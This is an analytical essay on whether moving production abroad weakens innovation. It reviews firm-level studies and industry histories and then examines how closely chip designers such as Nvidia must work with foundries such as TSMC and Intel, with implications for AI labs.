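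For every 1% increase in offshoring, patents in the affected categories were about 0.40% to 0.47% lower than they would otherwise have been. Because this effect compounds, a doubling of offshoring multiplies patents by 2 to the power of −0.40 to −0.47, a fall of about 24% to 28%. Branstetter and colleagues overstate this fall as 40% to 47%. The effect appeared by 2003 and was still there in 2011. Patents overall were growing quickly in these years, so in practice patents for the offshored products grew more slowly.

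The drop was mostly in patents on new products. Patents on manufacturing processes also fell a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. If the firms had lost the ability to innovate, process patents should have fallen most, so the authors think the firms' incentives changed instead. Before 2001, a Taiwanese laptop maker could cut its costs only by improving its production process at home, and that had limits. Once it could produce in China, the old laptop became cheap enough to keep selling, and the company could put off the risky job of designing a replacement.

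The companies' patents on other products support this reading. They rose in categories that the rule change had not affected, mainly in technologies similar to those of the offshored products and mainly on new products. Companies seem to have moved engineers from the offshored products to these categories. In interviews in 2018, a manager at one firm said it had "built the chicken in China" but had to feed it with new products developed in Taiwan. The estimated gain in patents was smaller than the loss on offshored products, though the estimate leaves out engineers who took jobs at other companies.

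Several things weaken these conclusions:

- The result depends on the comparison group. Patents in the newly permitted categories fell behind those in categories that Taiwan continued to ban, such as aircraft engine parts. They did not fall clearly behind categories that Taiwan had never restricted. The authors suggest that firms had already adjusted their research on products they could always offshore. But the banned products were an unusual group, and something else may have raised patenting there.
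- The difference between product and process patents is less certain than it sounds. The range of plausible effects on process patents overlaps the range for product patents, so some loss of process skills is still possible.
- Customs data start in 2000, one year before the change. The economists therefore couldn't check whether offshoring was already growing faster in some categories.
- Compared with Japanese and South Korean firms in the same technologies, Taiwanese firms fell behind at first, but the gap narrowed over time and by 2011 it was no longer statistically clear.

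This is the best study of offshoring by Taiwanese electronics firms, but its biggest limitation for AI is that it leaves out semiconductors, the industry that now matters most to AI. Taiwan opened that industry to investment in China slowly and case by case, apparently to keep its most dynamic parts at home. The study excludes chips because the government might have chosen what could move based on how promising it was, which would bring back the selection problem.

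### Moving finished goods or buying parts

Evidence from Denmark is more encouraging. *Heterogeneous Globalization, Offshoring, and Reorganization*, by Bernard, Fort and colleagues, uses a survey that asked Danish firms directly about offshoring. Firms that moved production to low-wage countries kept making the same kinds of goods at home, but the Danish versions became more expensive, which suggests higher quality. The firms also shifted jobs from physical production to innovation and technology. They appear to have moved production of the cheap versions abroad and used the freed resources to make better ones. These changes happened at the same time as the offshoring, but that is weaker evidence than firms' responses to a change in the law that they didn't choose.

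The Canadian study by Gu and colleagues points the other way. They followed 6,024 manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2011, when imports from China grew quickly. They looked at parts and materials that firms bought from low-wage countries, whereas the Danish study looked at finished goods the firms also made themselves. To deal with selection, they used improvements in the quality of Chinese products, which gave firms more reason to buy from China if they already imported the kinds of goods that improved most. They estimated these improvements from goods shipped to the United States so that events at Canadian firms would not affect the measure.

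Buying parts from low-wage countries cut the firms' research spending by 15% over the nine years. About half of the drop came from firms that kept doing research but spent less on it, and half from firms that stopped or never started. Work sent to foreign labs didn't explain the drop. Among firms that kept doing research, research spending fell roughly in line with the number of employees, so these firms were shrinking at home more than they were turning away from research.

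Profits rose even as research fell, and a simple model shows how this can happen. A firm spends money on research to get a probability *a* of developing a new product. The new product would earn $\pi_H$, and if the research fails the firm earns $\pi_L$ from its old one. Research costs $a^2/2$, so expected profit is

$$a\,\pi_H + (1-a)\,\pi_L - \frac{a^2}{2}.$$

The firm's best choice is $a = \pi_H - \pi_L$, the extra profit the new product would earn over the old one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the new product would earn 0.70 and the old one earns 0.40. The firm aims for a 30% chance of success and expects a profit of 0.445. If Chinese parts then improve, the old product benefits more because it uses more of them. Suppose it now earns 0.55 and the new one would earn 0.75. The firm's expected profit rises to 0.57, but it aims for only a 20% chance of success because it has less to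 gain from innovating.

Moving production abroad can make parts cheaper, which prolongs the life of an old product. Moving only the low-end version abroad can also free a firm's domestic staff to work on the high-end one. The first effect is close to the argument about incentives that Fuchs and Kirchain made for optoelectronics. Together, the two effects explain why Denmark and Canada might differ.

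Company size may matter as well. Among the Canadian firms that were not multinationals, those that already did research cut their research spending by about 10%. At multinationals it rose by about 1%, but the margin of error was wide enough that it could have fallen or risen by several percent. The study's proposed explanation is that large firms gain more because they can spread the cost of an innovation over more sales. The study excludes firms that went out of business, which matters because the period includes the 2008 financial crisis, and it measures research spending rather than discoveries.

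Gu and colleagues also tested imports from high-wage countries and found no clear effect on research. In earlier work they review, French firms that imported more from China showed no clear change in patenting. Norwegian firms did more research when they imported more from rich countries, but not when they imported more from low-wage countries. Taiwan's income per person in 2002 was well above the Canadian study's $5,000 cutoff for a low-wage country, so the Canadian losses are a poor guide to what happens when an American firm buys chips there.

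### From manufacturers to AI labs

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic never ran chip factories, so they had no production to move. Fort and colleagues would classify them as "never-manufacturing" firms. As a group, those firms produced about as many patents per worker as manufacturers did throughout the period, but the group includes software companies and many others that resemble a frontier lab only in having no factory. Firms that gave up their factories are also a poor comparison, because they may still use what their engineers learned on the factory floor, which AI labs never had.

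Patents are also a poor measure of innovation at AI labs, because much of what makes a model good may stay secret or appear in papers. When an audience member at the workshop asked Fort about unpatented innovation, she answered that counting it would make the shift toward firms without factories look even stronger, which is plausible for software. For AI, the better test would be whether labs with closer ties to chip production train better models with the same compute.

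The incentive argument probably works in the opposite direction for a frontier lab. In the Canadian model, better parts discourage research because the old product uses more of them than the new one, but a lab's next model usually needs more compute than its last. If better chips raise the old model's earnings from 0.40 to 0.45 and the new model's from 0.70 to 0.85, the best research effort rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Cheap chips could still discourage research if they made running an existing model so profitable that a lab saw little point in training another, but that seems unlikely with several labs competing to have the best model.

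These studies fit chip designers better, though still not closely. Branstetter and colleagues argue that if offshoring destroyed research ability anywhere, it would have done so at Taiwanese electronics firms, which specialized in the small process improvements that depend most on factories. They conclude that the United States has even less reason to worry, and note that Apple and Nvidia moved away from manufacturing and went on to lead their industries. This argument is reasonable for laptops and phones, but Nvidia has less control over its manufacturing because a separate company makes its chips. A Taiwanese company that opened its own plant in China could send its engineers there and order the plant to share what it learned.

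These results also all leave out damage to the industrial commons, which falls on neighboring firms. A study that compares firms or products can miss this damage because the firms in the comparison group suffer too. Branstetter and colleagues followed engineers' work only within companies, and Fort said at the workshop that effects between firms were the more important question for policy. The studies with the best causal evidence also cover only about ten years, which may be too short to show a slow loss of skills.

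## Which industries lost their lead after production left, and which kept it?

Histories of whole industries can show slow or widespread damage that studies of individual firms miss. They are worse at showing what caused it, because many things change at once and each industry has only one history. Writers who think offshoring erodes research usually point to American televisions, displays, batteries and solar panels. Those who disagree can point to disk drives and Apple.

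### Televisions and flat screens

American television makers began looking for cheaper places to build their sets in the late 1960s. RCA and Zenith thought that color television had matured and that only cost still mattered, so they moved production to Asia. Sony and other Japanese companies meanwhile kept improving both their sets and their factories. Kota and Mahoney argue in *Loss of the Industrial Commons is An Existential Threat to U.S. Prosperity* that the United States lost much more than assembly jobs. In their account, the American companies also lost the engineering skills that went with production, which helps explain why they later missed the shift to flat screens.

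The dates don't fit this account very well. American output of color sets nearly doubled between 1971 and 1981, from 5.4 million to 10.5 million, according to Alic and Harris (1986). The number of workers fell by half, partly because companies used more foreign parts and partly because they automated and designed sets with fewer parts. Zenith began assembling televisions in Mexico only in 1985. Over the next eight years it moved nearly all of its assembly there and kept one small plant in Missouri, Reason's *Trade* (1993) reported. By 1985, most observers had considered American consumer electronics a lost industry for about a decade.

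American companies lost their lead in televisions while much of the final assembly stayed in Tennessee, Indiana and elsewhere in the United States. *Television Receivers and Video Monitors* (Kitzmiller, 1992), a report for the US International Trade Commission, lists 19 companies making televisions in the country in 1990, more than ever before. But foreign-controlled companies made almost 90% of the sets. General Electric had bought RCA in 1986 and then passed the television business to the French company Thomson, which left Zenith as the last major American-controlled maker. Most of the electronics production had left the country, since virtually every producer had plants in Mexico that could fill circuit boards with components.

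Sanderson (1989), in *The Consumer Electronics Industry And the Future Of American Manufacturing*, called offshore production a symptom of the industry's decline rather than its cause. When Japanese televisions began to undercut theirs, American companies hired cheaper workers abroad to do the same assembly by hand. Hitachi, Matsushita and others developed machines to insert the components, and Japanese firms were using automated assembly equipment by 1968. Hitachi introduced the first all-transistor color set in 1969. A set with fewer parts took less labor and broke down less often, so Japanese televisions became cheaper and more reliable. Because their sets needed fewer repairs, Japanese makers could sell directly to discount stores, while American makers relied on networks of dealers who did repairs.

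RCA and Zenith cut their research staff as they moved production, so it is hard to tell whether the move weakened research or managers had given up on both. Sanderson leans toward the second explanation, but she thinks offshoring made matters worse. It widened the gap between the engineers who designed the television sets and those who worked out how to make them, and it taught foreign suppliers skills they later used to compete.

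Governments also influenced the outcome. Japan's trade ministry sponsored joint research on transistors for televisions, and the country's safety and quality tests, which took up to a year, held back American sets. American trade policy sometimes backfired. According to Quartz's *The origin of your TV set is a simple lesson*, limits on Japanese imports in 1977 mainly gave Taiwanese and Korean companies an opening.

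The United States never had a large flat-panel display industry to move, although American laboratories developed much of the technology. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Flat Panel Displays in Perspective* (1995), the companies that could have made displays either decided not to or couldn't get funding for the factories. Japan ended up with 95% of the market.

More television assembly at home probably wouldn't have changed this. Factories make liquid crystal panels with methods similar to those used for chips, and the United States still had a large chip industry. It also had customers, since American companies led the market for laptops, the main early use for good panels. The clearest difference was that Japanese companies invested billions of dollars in panel factories and American companies didn't. In 1994 the Pentagon started a program to help create an American panel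 industry with 15% of world production by 2000. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought this was unlikely, and it didn't happen.

Losing display production did less harm to the companies that bought displays. Bardsley wrote in *National Technology Roadmap for Flat Panel Displays* (1998) that much of the financial reward had gone to American laptop makers such as IBM and Compaq. Corning, an American company, also kept its lead in the special glass that panels need. But buyers did have trouble getting displays. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Japanese producers were unwilling to make custom displays for the American military, and a shortage of panels hurt Apple and other laptop makers.

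### Cameras, e-readers, batteries and solar panels

The clearest example of lost skills comes from Willy Shih's time at Kodak, before he and Gary Pisano developed their theory of the industrial commons. When Shih took over Kodak's consumer digital business in 1997, the company was trying to make digital cameras on a highly automated line in Rochester, New York. In Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih* (2012), he recalled finding no American expertise in the displays, image sensors, zoom lenses or tiny motors that the cameras needed, and even shutter buttons were a problem. Kodak had stopped making all but the simplest cameras decades earlier, because the profits were in film, and American television makers had sent their electronics work to Asia. Digital cameras hardly existed at the time and played no part in either decision.

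Here the skills clearly left before anyone needed them, as the erosion argument requires. Even so, an American supplier of shutter buttons might not have saved the Rochester line. Shih said his labor costs there were more than 100 times China's. He is also one of the main advocates of the theory his story supports.

Amazon's Kindle e-reader is a similar but weaker case. Its screen uses tiny beads that move when a voltage is applied, a technology from MIT that E Ink commercialized in Cambridge, Massachusetts. E Ink had to go to Asia to make the complete screen because American manufacturers no longer had the necessary skills. The United States missed out on making the screens, and perhaps on later products that would have used the same skills. But the invention still reached the market, and Amazon, an American company, sold the product.

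The rechargeable lithium-ion battery industry also never took hold in the United States. Sales grew from almost nothing in 1992 to more than $3 billion in 2003, first from factories in Japan and then also from China and South Korea. A 2005 study by the Advanced Technology Program, a US government fund for industrial research, examined why no American company made these batteries in large volumes. Americans had done some of the leading research, and US battery companies knew the technology was important, but they chose not to compete with stronger rivals overseas. The study also warned that technology development might follow manufacturing to East Asia.

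By the late 2000s the United States had promising start-ups with new lithium-ion technology for cars, so research had not disappeared. Few of them could raise the money for a factory, according to the National Academies, and in 2009 the federal government awarded $2.4 billion in grants to battery makers and their suppliers. Kota and Mahoney cite an MIT study that found the same problem among 150 start-ups based on MIT research. These companies could pay for development and a first demonstration at home, but most went abroad when they needed more capital, production skills and large customers. This suggests that the United States lacked investors willing to fund factories at least as much as it lacked people who knew how to run them.

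Solar panels are the hardest case to interpret, because Chinese makers had both government money and nearby electronics suppliers. Shih also blames the loss of American skills in processing silicon, which chips and solar cells both require. But the subsidies could have produced the same result even if American skills had remained. Comparing countries that had subsidies but few electronics suppliers with countries that had the suppliers but no subsidies would help separate the two causes. Without that comparison, the solar case shows that production can move quickly but provides little evidence about whether research suffers.

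### Optoelectronics

Fuchs and Kirchain's work on optoelectronics is the most detailed of the erosion cases because it traces a company's choice of design to the cost of individual production steps. Telecom companies use optoelectronic components to send data through optical fiber. Component makers competed to bring out the newest technology first until the telecom bubble burst in 2000, after which they had to cut costs to survive.

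They could do this with a better design or cheaper labor. In *Changing Paths*, Fuchs and Kirchain (2007) studied a device that combines a laser with a modulator, the part that puts data onto the laser's light. The old design uses separate parts in one package, and the new one puts both on a single chip.

The researchers conducted more than 100 interviews and built a computer model of a factory. In a later summary, Fuchs and Kirchain describe data from 10 manufacturers in the United States and East Asia, covering more than 150 process steps for each design. The model used these data to calculate what one unit would cost at a given production volume.

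At 30,000 units a year in an American plant, the new design cost $92 (14%) less than the old one, even though only 2.3% of the new chips worked, compared with 3.9% of the separate lasers and 7.9% of the separate modulators. Packaging and testing were so expensive that removing a part saved more than the extra waste cost.

Moving the old design to East Asia saved even more, about $193 a unit. Workers there cost an average of $2.60 an hour instead of $15, and plants ran 360 days a year instead of 240. The old design made in Asia was therefore about $101 cheaper than the new design made in the United States.

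A company might have done best by making the new design in Asia. If Asian plants had matched American yields, the new design would have cost $83 less there than the old one. But production engineers expected yields to fall further and output to "grind to a halt". An American line could go days without producing a working device. Engineers often couldn't test a device fully until it was finished, so they had trouble finding which step had gone wrong. Design, production and test engineers visited the factory floor several times a day. A product lasted only about three years, often too short for yields to settle.

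During assembly, workers aligned the lasers with lenses by hand, which was harder with more powerful lasers. One company sent a team of American workers to its new Asian plant for two weeks to teach the technique, but the training failed. Equipment that broke down in Asia could stay out of order for one to three days because few people nearby knew how to fix it.

Lost contact with skilled people explains much of Fuchs and Kirchain's result, though they emphasize lost incentives. Lower wages reduced the new design's advantage only slightly, from $92 to $83. The bigger problem was that companies could make the design only in the expensive location, because the necessary knowledge wasn't available elsewhere.

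The companies had two other options. They could have raised the yield of the new chips from 2.3% to 3.3%, enough to beat the old design from Asia, but that would have taken time and money they couldn't spare. Or they could have kept an American plant for the new design and an Asian plant for the old one, but in 2001 the entire market for this device was about 30,000 units a year, roughly what one plant had to make to be efficient. Seven of the eight component makers with American headquarters moved production offshore and made the old design there.

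The next improvement looked even harder to justify. Engineers wanted to add an isolator, another part of the transmitter, to the same chip. Fuchs and Kirchain assumed, very generously, that adding it would cost nothing. At 100,000 units a year, the old approach in Asia would still be cheaper if companies there could buy their materials for 35% less. Two people from different companies thought that discount was realistic.

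None of the companies that supplied production data made the laser chips in low-wage Asia, so the researchers estimated costs there from differences between assembly plants. Fuchs and Kirchain also feared that companies would stop developing chips that could one day carry data inside computers as light, but their study ended too early to show whether this happened. In early conversations, American companies said that Japanese competitors might already be well ahead in combining parts on one chip. Japan's government supported the research and its companies tended to plan further ahead, so American companies may have been falling behind for reasons other than moving production abroad.

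### Disk drives and Apple

Makers of hard disk drives also moved production to Asia, and the American companies came to dominate the industry. McKendrick, Doner and Haggard found in *From Silicon Valley to Singapore* that these companies kept almost all of their fundamental research and product development in the United States, mainly in California, and concentrated manufacturing in Singapore and later in Thailand and Malaysia as well. The researchers credit this division for the companies' success, since each location specialized in what it did best.

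Seagate was one of the first disk-drive makers to move production overseas. In the early 1980s it moved all its assembly from Scotts Valley, California, to Singapore, citing the "high cost, marginal quality and poor availability of labor" at home.

*Offshoring under Oligopoly* (Igami, 2014) covers 151 companies that sold hard disk drives between 1976 and 1998, of which 42 moved production offshore. By 1996, all but one of the surviving major makers had done so. Companies with offshore plants sold, on average, more than twice as many drives as companies that kept production at home, and most of the companies that left the industry had kept production at home.

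Igami found little evidence that successful companies were simply more likely to move. The movers' market shares started to grow after they moved. He also simulated a US policy that discouraged American companies from leaving while foreign competitors were free to do so. In the simulation, the foreign companies eventually drove the Americans out of the market. Igami's model treats drives from different companies as nearly identical and leaves out the quality of their research, but it shows how keeping production at home could have destroyed the companies that paid for the research.

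The arrangement lasted. A book co-edited by Martin Kenney reported that the United States no longer made any disk drives but that American workers still earned 60% of the industry's wages, according to UC Davis' *Sending Manufacturing Jobs Offshore Will Continue, Book Says*. Only three companies still make hard drives, and two of them, Seagate and Western Digital, have roots in California. Both told investors in early 2026 that they had already sold nearly all of that year's high-capacity drives to AI datacenters, according to Gillware's *How a Hard Drive Is Made in 2026* (2026).

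Disk-drive makers differed from television makers in at least two ways. They kept investing in research at home after production left, while RCA and Zenith cut back. They also owned the plants they moved production to, at least in the moves that Igami counted, so a California engineer with a question about production could ask a colleague. RCA sold video recorders made by Hitachi under its own name, so it had far less opportunity to learn how to build the next version.

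Apple doesn't own its main factories, yet it has also kept its lead. Shih said its product staff spend a lot of time in China "near the factories, working out problems". When designers need to be close to production, he said, companies "just fill the sky with planes". Apple's example suggests that contact with production matters, but that a rich company can pay for travel instead of locating nearby. A start-up with a dozen engineers could not afford that much travel.

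Apple's example is less reassuring for a country than for a company, because its suppliers in China learned to build complicated devices in huge numbers and can use those skills for other customers. Kota and Mahoney describe contract manufacturers of televisions and photocopiers that later competed with the companies that had hired them. Apple has avoided this so far, but a new American phone company would probably still need suppliers in Asia.

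### Did the writers pick the cases because of how they ended?

Kota and Mahoney want the government to create a cabinet-level agency for manufacturing, and they naturally describe industries that the United States lost. This can make offshoring look harmful even if it has no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 industries move production abroad and 20 keep it at home, and that 5 in each group later lose their lead, so moving makes no difference. A writer who looks only for industries that moved and then declined would still find five convincing examples and no exceptions.

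There are exceptions. Japanese companies built their early display factories at home, and South Korean and Taiwanese companies overtook them anyway. Chip packaging and testing, which Kota and Mahoney list among the early losses, had begun to leave the United States by the 1970s, but American companies went on to lead the world in chip design.

The success stories have the same problem. People study Apple because it succeeded, and they hear less about the computer brands that also outsourced production and then disappeared. Igami's study is more trustworthy on this point because it includes the companies that failed.

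Few of the industries that lost their technical lead had clearly lost production first. Kodak's suppliers did leave before the company needed them. Optoelectronics companies also moved production first, but nobody had yet measured the later damage. Television offshoring began at about the same time as Japanese companies automated. American display and lithium-ion battery makers never had large-scale production to lose, though the United States may have lost related skills when electronics makers left.

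Foreign competitors also had advantages unrelated to nearness. Besides subsidies and protected home markets, Sanderson points to cheaper capital in Japan, which let companies wait longer for a return. She adds that many American electronics companies retreated into defense work, where they faced little foreign competition and had less reason to learn to manufacture cheaply. Either factor could have led American companies to lose the consumer market even if they had never opened a factory abroad.

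### What the losing cases share

The companies that lost their lead more often stopped investing in the next generation of technology. RCA and Zenith cut research, battery and display companies declined to build factories, and most optoelectronics companies went back to an older design. Moving production abroad made it easier to stop investing, because it kept old products profitable for a while. Distance alone does not explain the losses, since Seagate kept its lead with plants in Singapore that were as far from California as any television factory in Taiwan.

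In most of the industries that lost their lead, the hard part was making the product well. A laboratory could show that a display or battery worked, but the winners were the companies that learned to make millions of them cheaply and reliably. Companies such as Compaq and Amazon could buy these parts and still build successful products. A frontier lab that buys or rents AI chips is more like Compaq than Zenith. These losses are therefore a more direct warning for companies that design or make chips than for those that train models on them.

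The table's ratings of modularity and process maturity are rough judgments based on Pisano and Shih's questions. They apply to the period when production moved or failed to start.

| Case | Modularity | Process maturity | Outcome for American companies | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color televisions | Medium | Still improving, though American makers thought it mature | Lost their lead, while foreign owners kept many US factories | Japanese automation, cheaper capital and a protected home market |
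| Flat-panel displays | Low | Immature | Never produced in large volumes, but laptop makers prospered | Japanese companies invested billions first |
| Kodak's digital cameras | Medium | Mixed | Could not find the parts at home | Very large wage gap with China |
| Kindle screens | Medium | Fairly mature | E Ink completed the screens in Asia and Amazon sold the product | Asia already had the display plants |
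| Lithium-ion batteries | Low | Immature | Never produced in large volumes | Companies chose not to compete and start-ups lacked capital |
| Solar panels | Low to medium | Improving | Lost production, with the effect on research unclear | Chinese subsidies |
| Optoelectronics | Low for the new design | Immature | Seven of eight moved and made the old design | Telecom crash and a tiny market |
| Disk drives | Medium | Changing quickly | Kept research at home and led the market | Lower costs drove out competitors, whatever the quality of research |
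| Apple | Medium | Mature assembly, newer components | Kept its design lead | Software, brand and money for constant travel |

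## How far apart can chip design and chip fabrication be?

American disk-drive makers could do their research in California and build drives in Singapore partly because they owned both the labs and the factories. Nvidia relies on a separate company, TSMC, to make its chips in a fab across an ocean. They can work this way because chip designers and fabs have spent more than forty years putting the information they need from each other into files.

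### From design rules to finished chips

The foundry first gives the designer a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describes one manufacturing process. The kit includes the design rules, such as how narrow wires can be and how close together they can run. It also includes mathematical models of the transistors, so designers can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it.

Foundries release the kit in numbered versions while they are still developing the process. Customers use an early version to try out small circuits, and by version 0.9 the rules have usually settled enough for them to begin a real product. In July 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that version 0.5 of the kit for Intel's next process, 14A, was complete and that version 0.9 was due in October (Tan and Zinsner, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, 2026). Intel doesn't expect risk production, in which a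 fab runs real wafers before it has fully proved a process, until the second half of 2027. So designers anywhere in the world can start work on chips before any fab can make them.

Most of the work after that is simulation. Engineers check that the chip's logic is correct, that signals arrive on time and that no part overheats, and software checks the layout against the design rules. The designer then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry uses it to make masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A full set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first wafers take several months, so a mistake at this stage is expensive and slow to fix.

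According to *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, a 2025 essay in American Affairs, an expert with a chip's tape-out and the matching PDK could work out how the transistors connect and eventually what the chip does. But the expert wouldn't learn from these files why the designers made their choices or how the foundry gets its machines to achieve the results the PDK describes. The chip designer and the foundry can therefore each improve their own half of the work without teaching the other how to do it.

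Designers test physical circuits as well as simulating them. Foundries put small test circuits from several customers on one wafer so that the customers share the cost of masks, and designers compare the results with their models. When the first full chips arrive, the designer's engineers power them up and look for faults. If only the wiring is wrong, replacing a few masks may fix the problem.

Then the fab has to raise the yield. A simple formula estimates it:

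$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

Here *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters and *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Suppose engineers cut *D* from 0.1 to 0.05 (both numbers are invented). The yield of a phone chip of 1 square centimeter rises from 90% to 95%. The yield of an AI chip of 8 square centimeters, about the size of Nvidia's largest dies, rises from 45% to 67%, so each wafer produces about 50% more good AI chips.

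AI chip designers therefore have more to gain from the fab's learning than most customers do. They can also design around defects. The die of Nvidia's 2022 H100 has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on, so a die with a few bad blocks is still usable. Nvidia can choose that number in California, but it needs good information about defects at the fab in Taiwan to choose well.

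### Which steps need people in the fab?

The people who develop and run the process have to be at the fab. They adjust hundreds of machines that affect each other, and when yield drops they may have to cut open a wafer and examine it under an electron microscope. Equipment makers such as ASML also station engineers at their customers' fabs. In 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan.

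The designer's engineers have much less reason to be on site. They can design, simulate and lay out the chip anywhere, and test it in their own lab. When the yield is poor, they can usually analyze the fab's test data remotely and send a few specialists if the data don't explain the problem. Packaging needs more visits, because the fault may lie in the dies, the memory or the way they fit together, and a different company may be responsible for each.

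### The companies that gave up their fabs

AMD and Intel make processors that run the same software, so their histories allow an unusually close comparison. In 2008 AMD gave up its fabs to the government of Abu Dhabi, which turned them into a foundry called GlobalFoundries. AMD gained little at first, because it still bought most of its wafers there and GlobalFoundries fell behind. In 2019 AMD moved its main processors to TSMC's 7 nm process while Intel was still selling mostly 14 nm chips, and it took market share from Intel in the following years. AMD benefited from the freedom to switch fabs, which Intel's designers mostly lacked, rather than from distance itself.

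American Affairs reports that by 2024 Intel was paying TSMC to make all of its most advanced processors, graphics chips and AI chips. Nvidia had overtaken Intel in AI long before then. A designer also doesn't have to accept a standard process, since TSMC made Nvidia's H100 on a version of its 4 nm-class technology customized for Nvidia.

Some evidence suggests that being near a foundry still helps designers. *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* says that about 20% of the world's chip designers work in Taiwan, partly because they had foundries nearby. These counts are rough, since the essay also puts close to half of all designers in the United States, while the Semiconductor Industry Association estimates the US share of design activity at 27%. Having many designers in Taiwan also doesn't show that they design better chips there. The evidence would be stronger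 if a Taiwanese company such as MediaTek regularly got more out of new TSMC processes than its American rivals. In AI chips, the leading designers are still American.

### Why designers and fabs now work more closely

Chip design and fabrication were never completely modular, and three changes have made them less so. For decades engineers could make a chip faster and cheaper mainly by shrinking its transistors. As this has become harder, they rely more on changing the circuits and the manufacturing process together, which the industry calls design-technology co-optimization. Designers who join only after the process design kit (PDK) is finished can no longer influence the process. In June 2026 Intel and the design-software company Cadence announced a multi-year agreement to co-optimize design and manufacturing for Intel's 14A process (TechNews, *結合 AI 驅動 EDA 工具，英特爾與 Cadence 聯手加速 14A 晶片設計與量產*,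 2026).

An example is backside power delivery, which puts the wires that supply electricity on the underside of the wafer. This leaves more room for signal wires on top but changes how heat leaves the transistors, so designers have to rethink their layouts. Intel's 18A process, now in volume production, has this feature. TSMC expects to introduce its own version with A16 in 2027, according to TrendForce.

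Co-optimization calls for designers and foundries to talk more, and earlier. That favors customers large enough for a foundry to consult years ahead, such as Nvidia and Apple, over a start-up next door to the fab. Cadence and Intel are separate companies headquartered in California, while Intel develops its processes in Oregon.

Packaging is a harder test, because a fault may not appear until the parts are assembled. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large dies in one package. In August 2024 the company told investors that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield, and press reports traced the problem to the connection between the two dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault and that TSMC had helped it recover quickly. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell products.

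Nvidia's trouble resembled Boeing's with the 787, but the delay was months rather than years. Engineers working in the same building might have caught the flaw before tape-out. But Huang blamed the design, so more time near the fab might not have helped, and Nvidia and TSMC fixed the flaw without moving closer together.

High-bandwidth memory is going the same way. Each stack sits on a base die that connects it to the processor, and memory makers used to build this die with their own technology. For the latest generation, HBM4, SK Hynix agreed in 2024 to have TSMC make the base die on a logic process. Memory makers are also starting to offer base dies with custom circuits. A custom stack can therefore involve a designer in California, a memory maker in South Korea and a foundry in Taiwan, which must agree on details that an industry standard used to settle.

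This work will probably pull some packaging and memory engineers toward Taiwan. But SK Hynix and TSMC have cooperated from different countries, so an American designer should be able to work with them too. The extra coordination does raise the cost of designing a chip, which hurts small designers more than it hurts Nvidia.

### Intel kept everything together and fell behind

Intel led the world in chipmaking for decades by designing and manufacturing its own chips. According to American Affairs, a company with a popular chip could afford to tune its factories to that chip and move to each new process early. This made the next chip cheaper and faster, which brought in more customers. Intel later lost its lead, which is evidence against the idea that designers and fabs do better in one company.

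Intel's 10 nm process, due in 2016, reached volume production only in 2019. By April 2024 Intel had fallen to last of the three companies still mass-producing advanced logic chips, and it could not make the 3 nm-class chips then in production elsewhere.

Close ties between Intel's designers and fabs made the 10 nm delay worse. Intel had designed its chips for its own processes, so it couldn't easily move a finished design elsewhere. The same ties made Intel a poor foundry for other companies. Its design groups asked for special treatment, and its manufacturing staff tended to see their job as serving those groups. Outside customers worried that Intel would make its own chips first or learn from their designs while fixing production problems. Its first attempt to sell foundry services ran from 2013 to 2018 and attracted few customers.

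Intel also had too few chips to make. American Affairs estimates that it sold 300 million to 400 million processors a year around 2014 and 190 million to 230 million by 2023. A modern fab costs $20 billion to $30 billion and needs to process about 100,000 wafers a month to be efficient. That would be enough for about 262 million processors a year, so Intel could no longer fill even one. TSMC had four fabs of that size, all in Taiwan, and orders from nearly everyone else. Engineers learn from every wafer, so TSMC probably learned faster, too.

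Some of Intel's mistakes had little to do with how it was organized. It turned down Apple's request to make a chip for the first iPhone and canceled an AI chip project led by Pat Gelsinger, who later became its chief executive. In 1997 it helped found the American research group that developed extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that now prints the finest patterns on chips, but it waited too long to use the technique in its own fabs. In 2024 Gelsinger blamed that delay for much of the damage to Intel.

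Intel's decline shows that keeping design and fabrication together isn't enough to stay ahead, though the decline had too many causes to show that the arrangement is harmful. The research on extreme ultraviolet lithography happened in California, but a competitor in Taiwan made better use of it than Intel did.

Intel has since recovered some ground. Tan and Zinsner reported that output on 18A, a 2 nm-class process, was about 25% above target in the second quarter of 2026. On November 18, Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A but didn't name the company. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use an improved version called 18A-P. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Microsoft also expanded a deal that uses Intel's packaging technology.

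Intel's foundry business still mostly serves Intel itself. Outside customers provided $293 million of its $5.8 billion in second-quarter revenue, or about 5%. It lost $2.1 billion that quarter and $1.9 billion in the next, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). Intel has tried to recover by separating its foundry and design businesses. Since 2024 it has reported their results separately, partly to reassure outside customers.

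### TSMC's research and the Arizona fabs

Even Intel never kept everything on one site. It develops new processes in Oregon and makes 18A chips in Chandler, Arizona, about 1,600 kilometers away. TSMC does its process research in Hsinchu, Taiwan, where it opened a new center in 2023 for 2 nm and later generations. It began volume production of 2 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025.

TSMC's Phoenix fab still makes 4 nm-class chips. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC unveiled the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made there. But TSMC is making two newer generations in Taiwan, and Intel runs Arizona's most advanced process in a neighboring city.

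Gelsinger thinks such fabs can't restore American leadership. In March 2025, a few months after Intel's board pushed him out, he told the Financial Times that the United States would not lead in semiconductors without domestic research and development, and that all of TSMC's was in Taiwan. TSMC had just announced a research center for Arizona, but it has said it will keep developing its newest processes in Taiwan. Its executives say the researchers who developed a new process need constant contact with the engineers running its first production line, and that the process can move abroad once it is stable.

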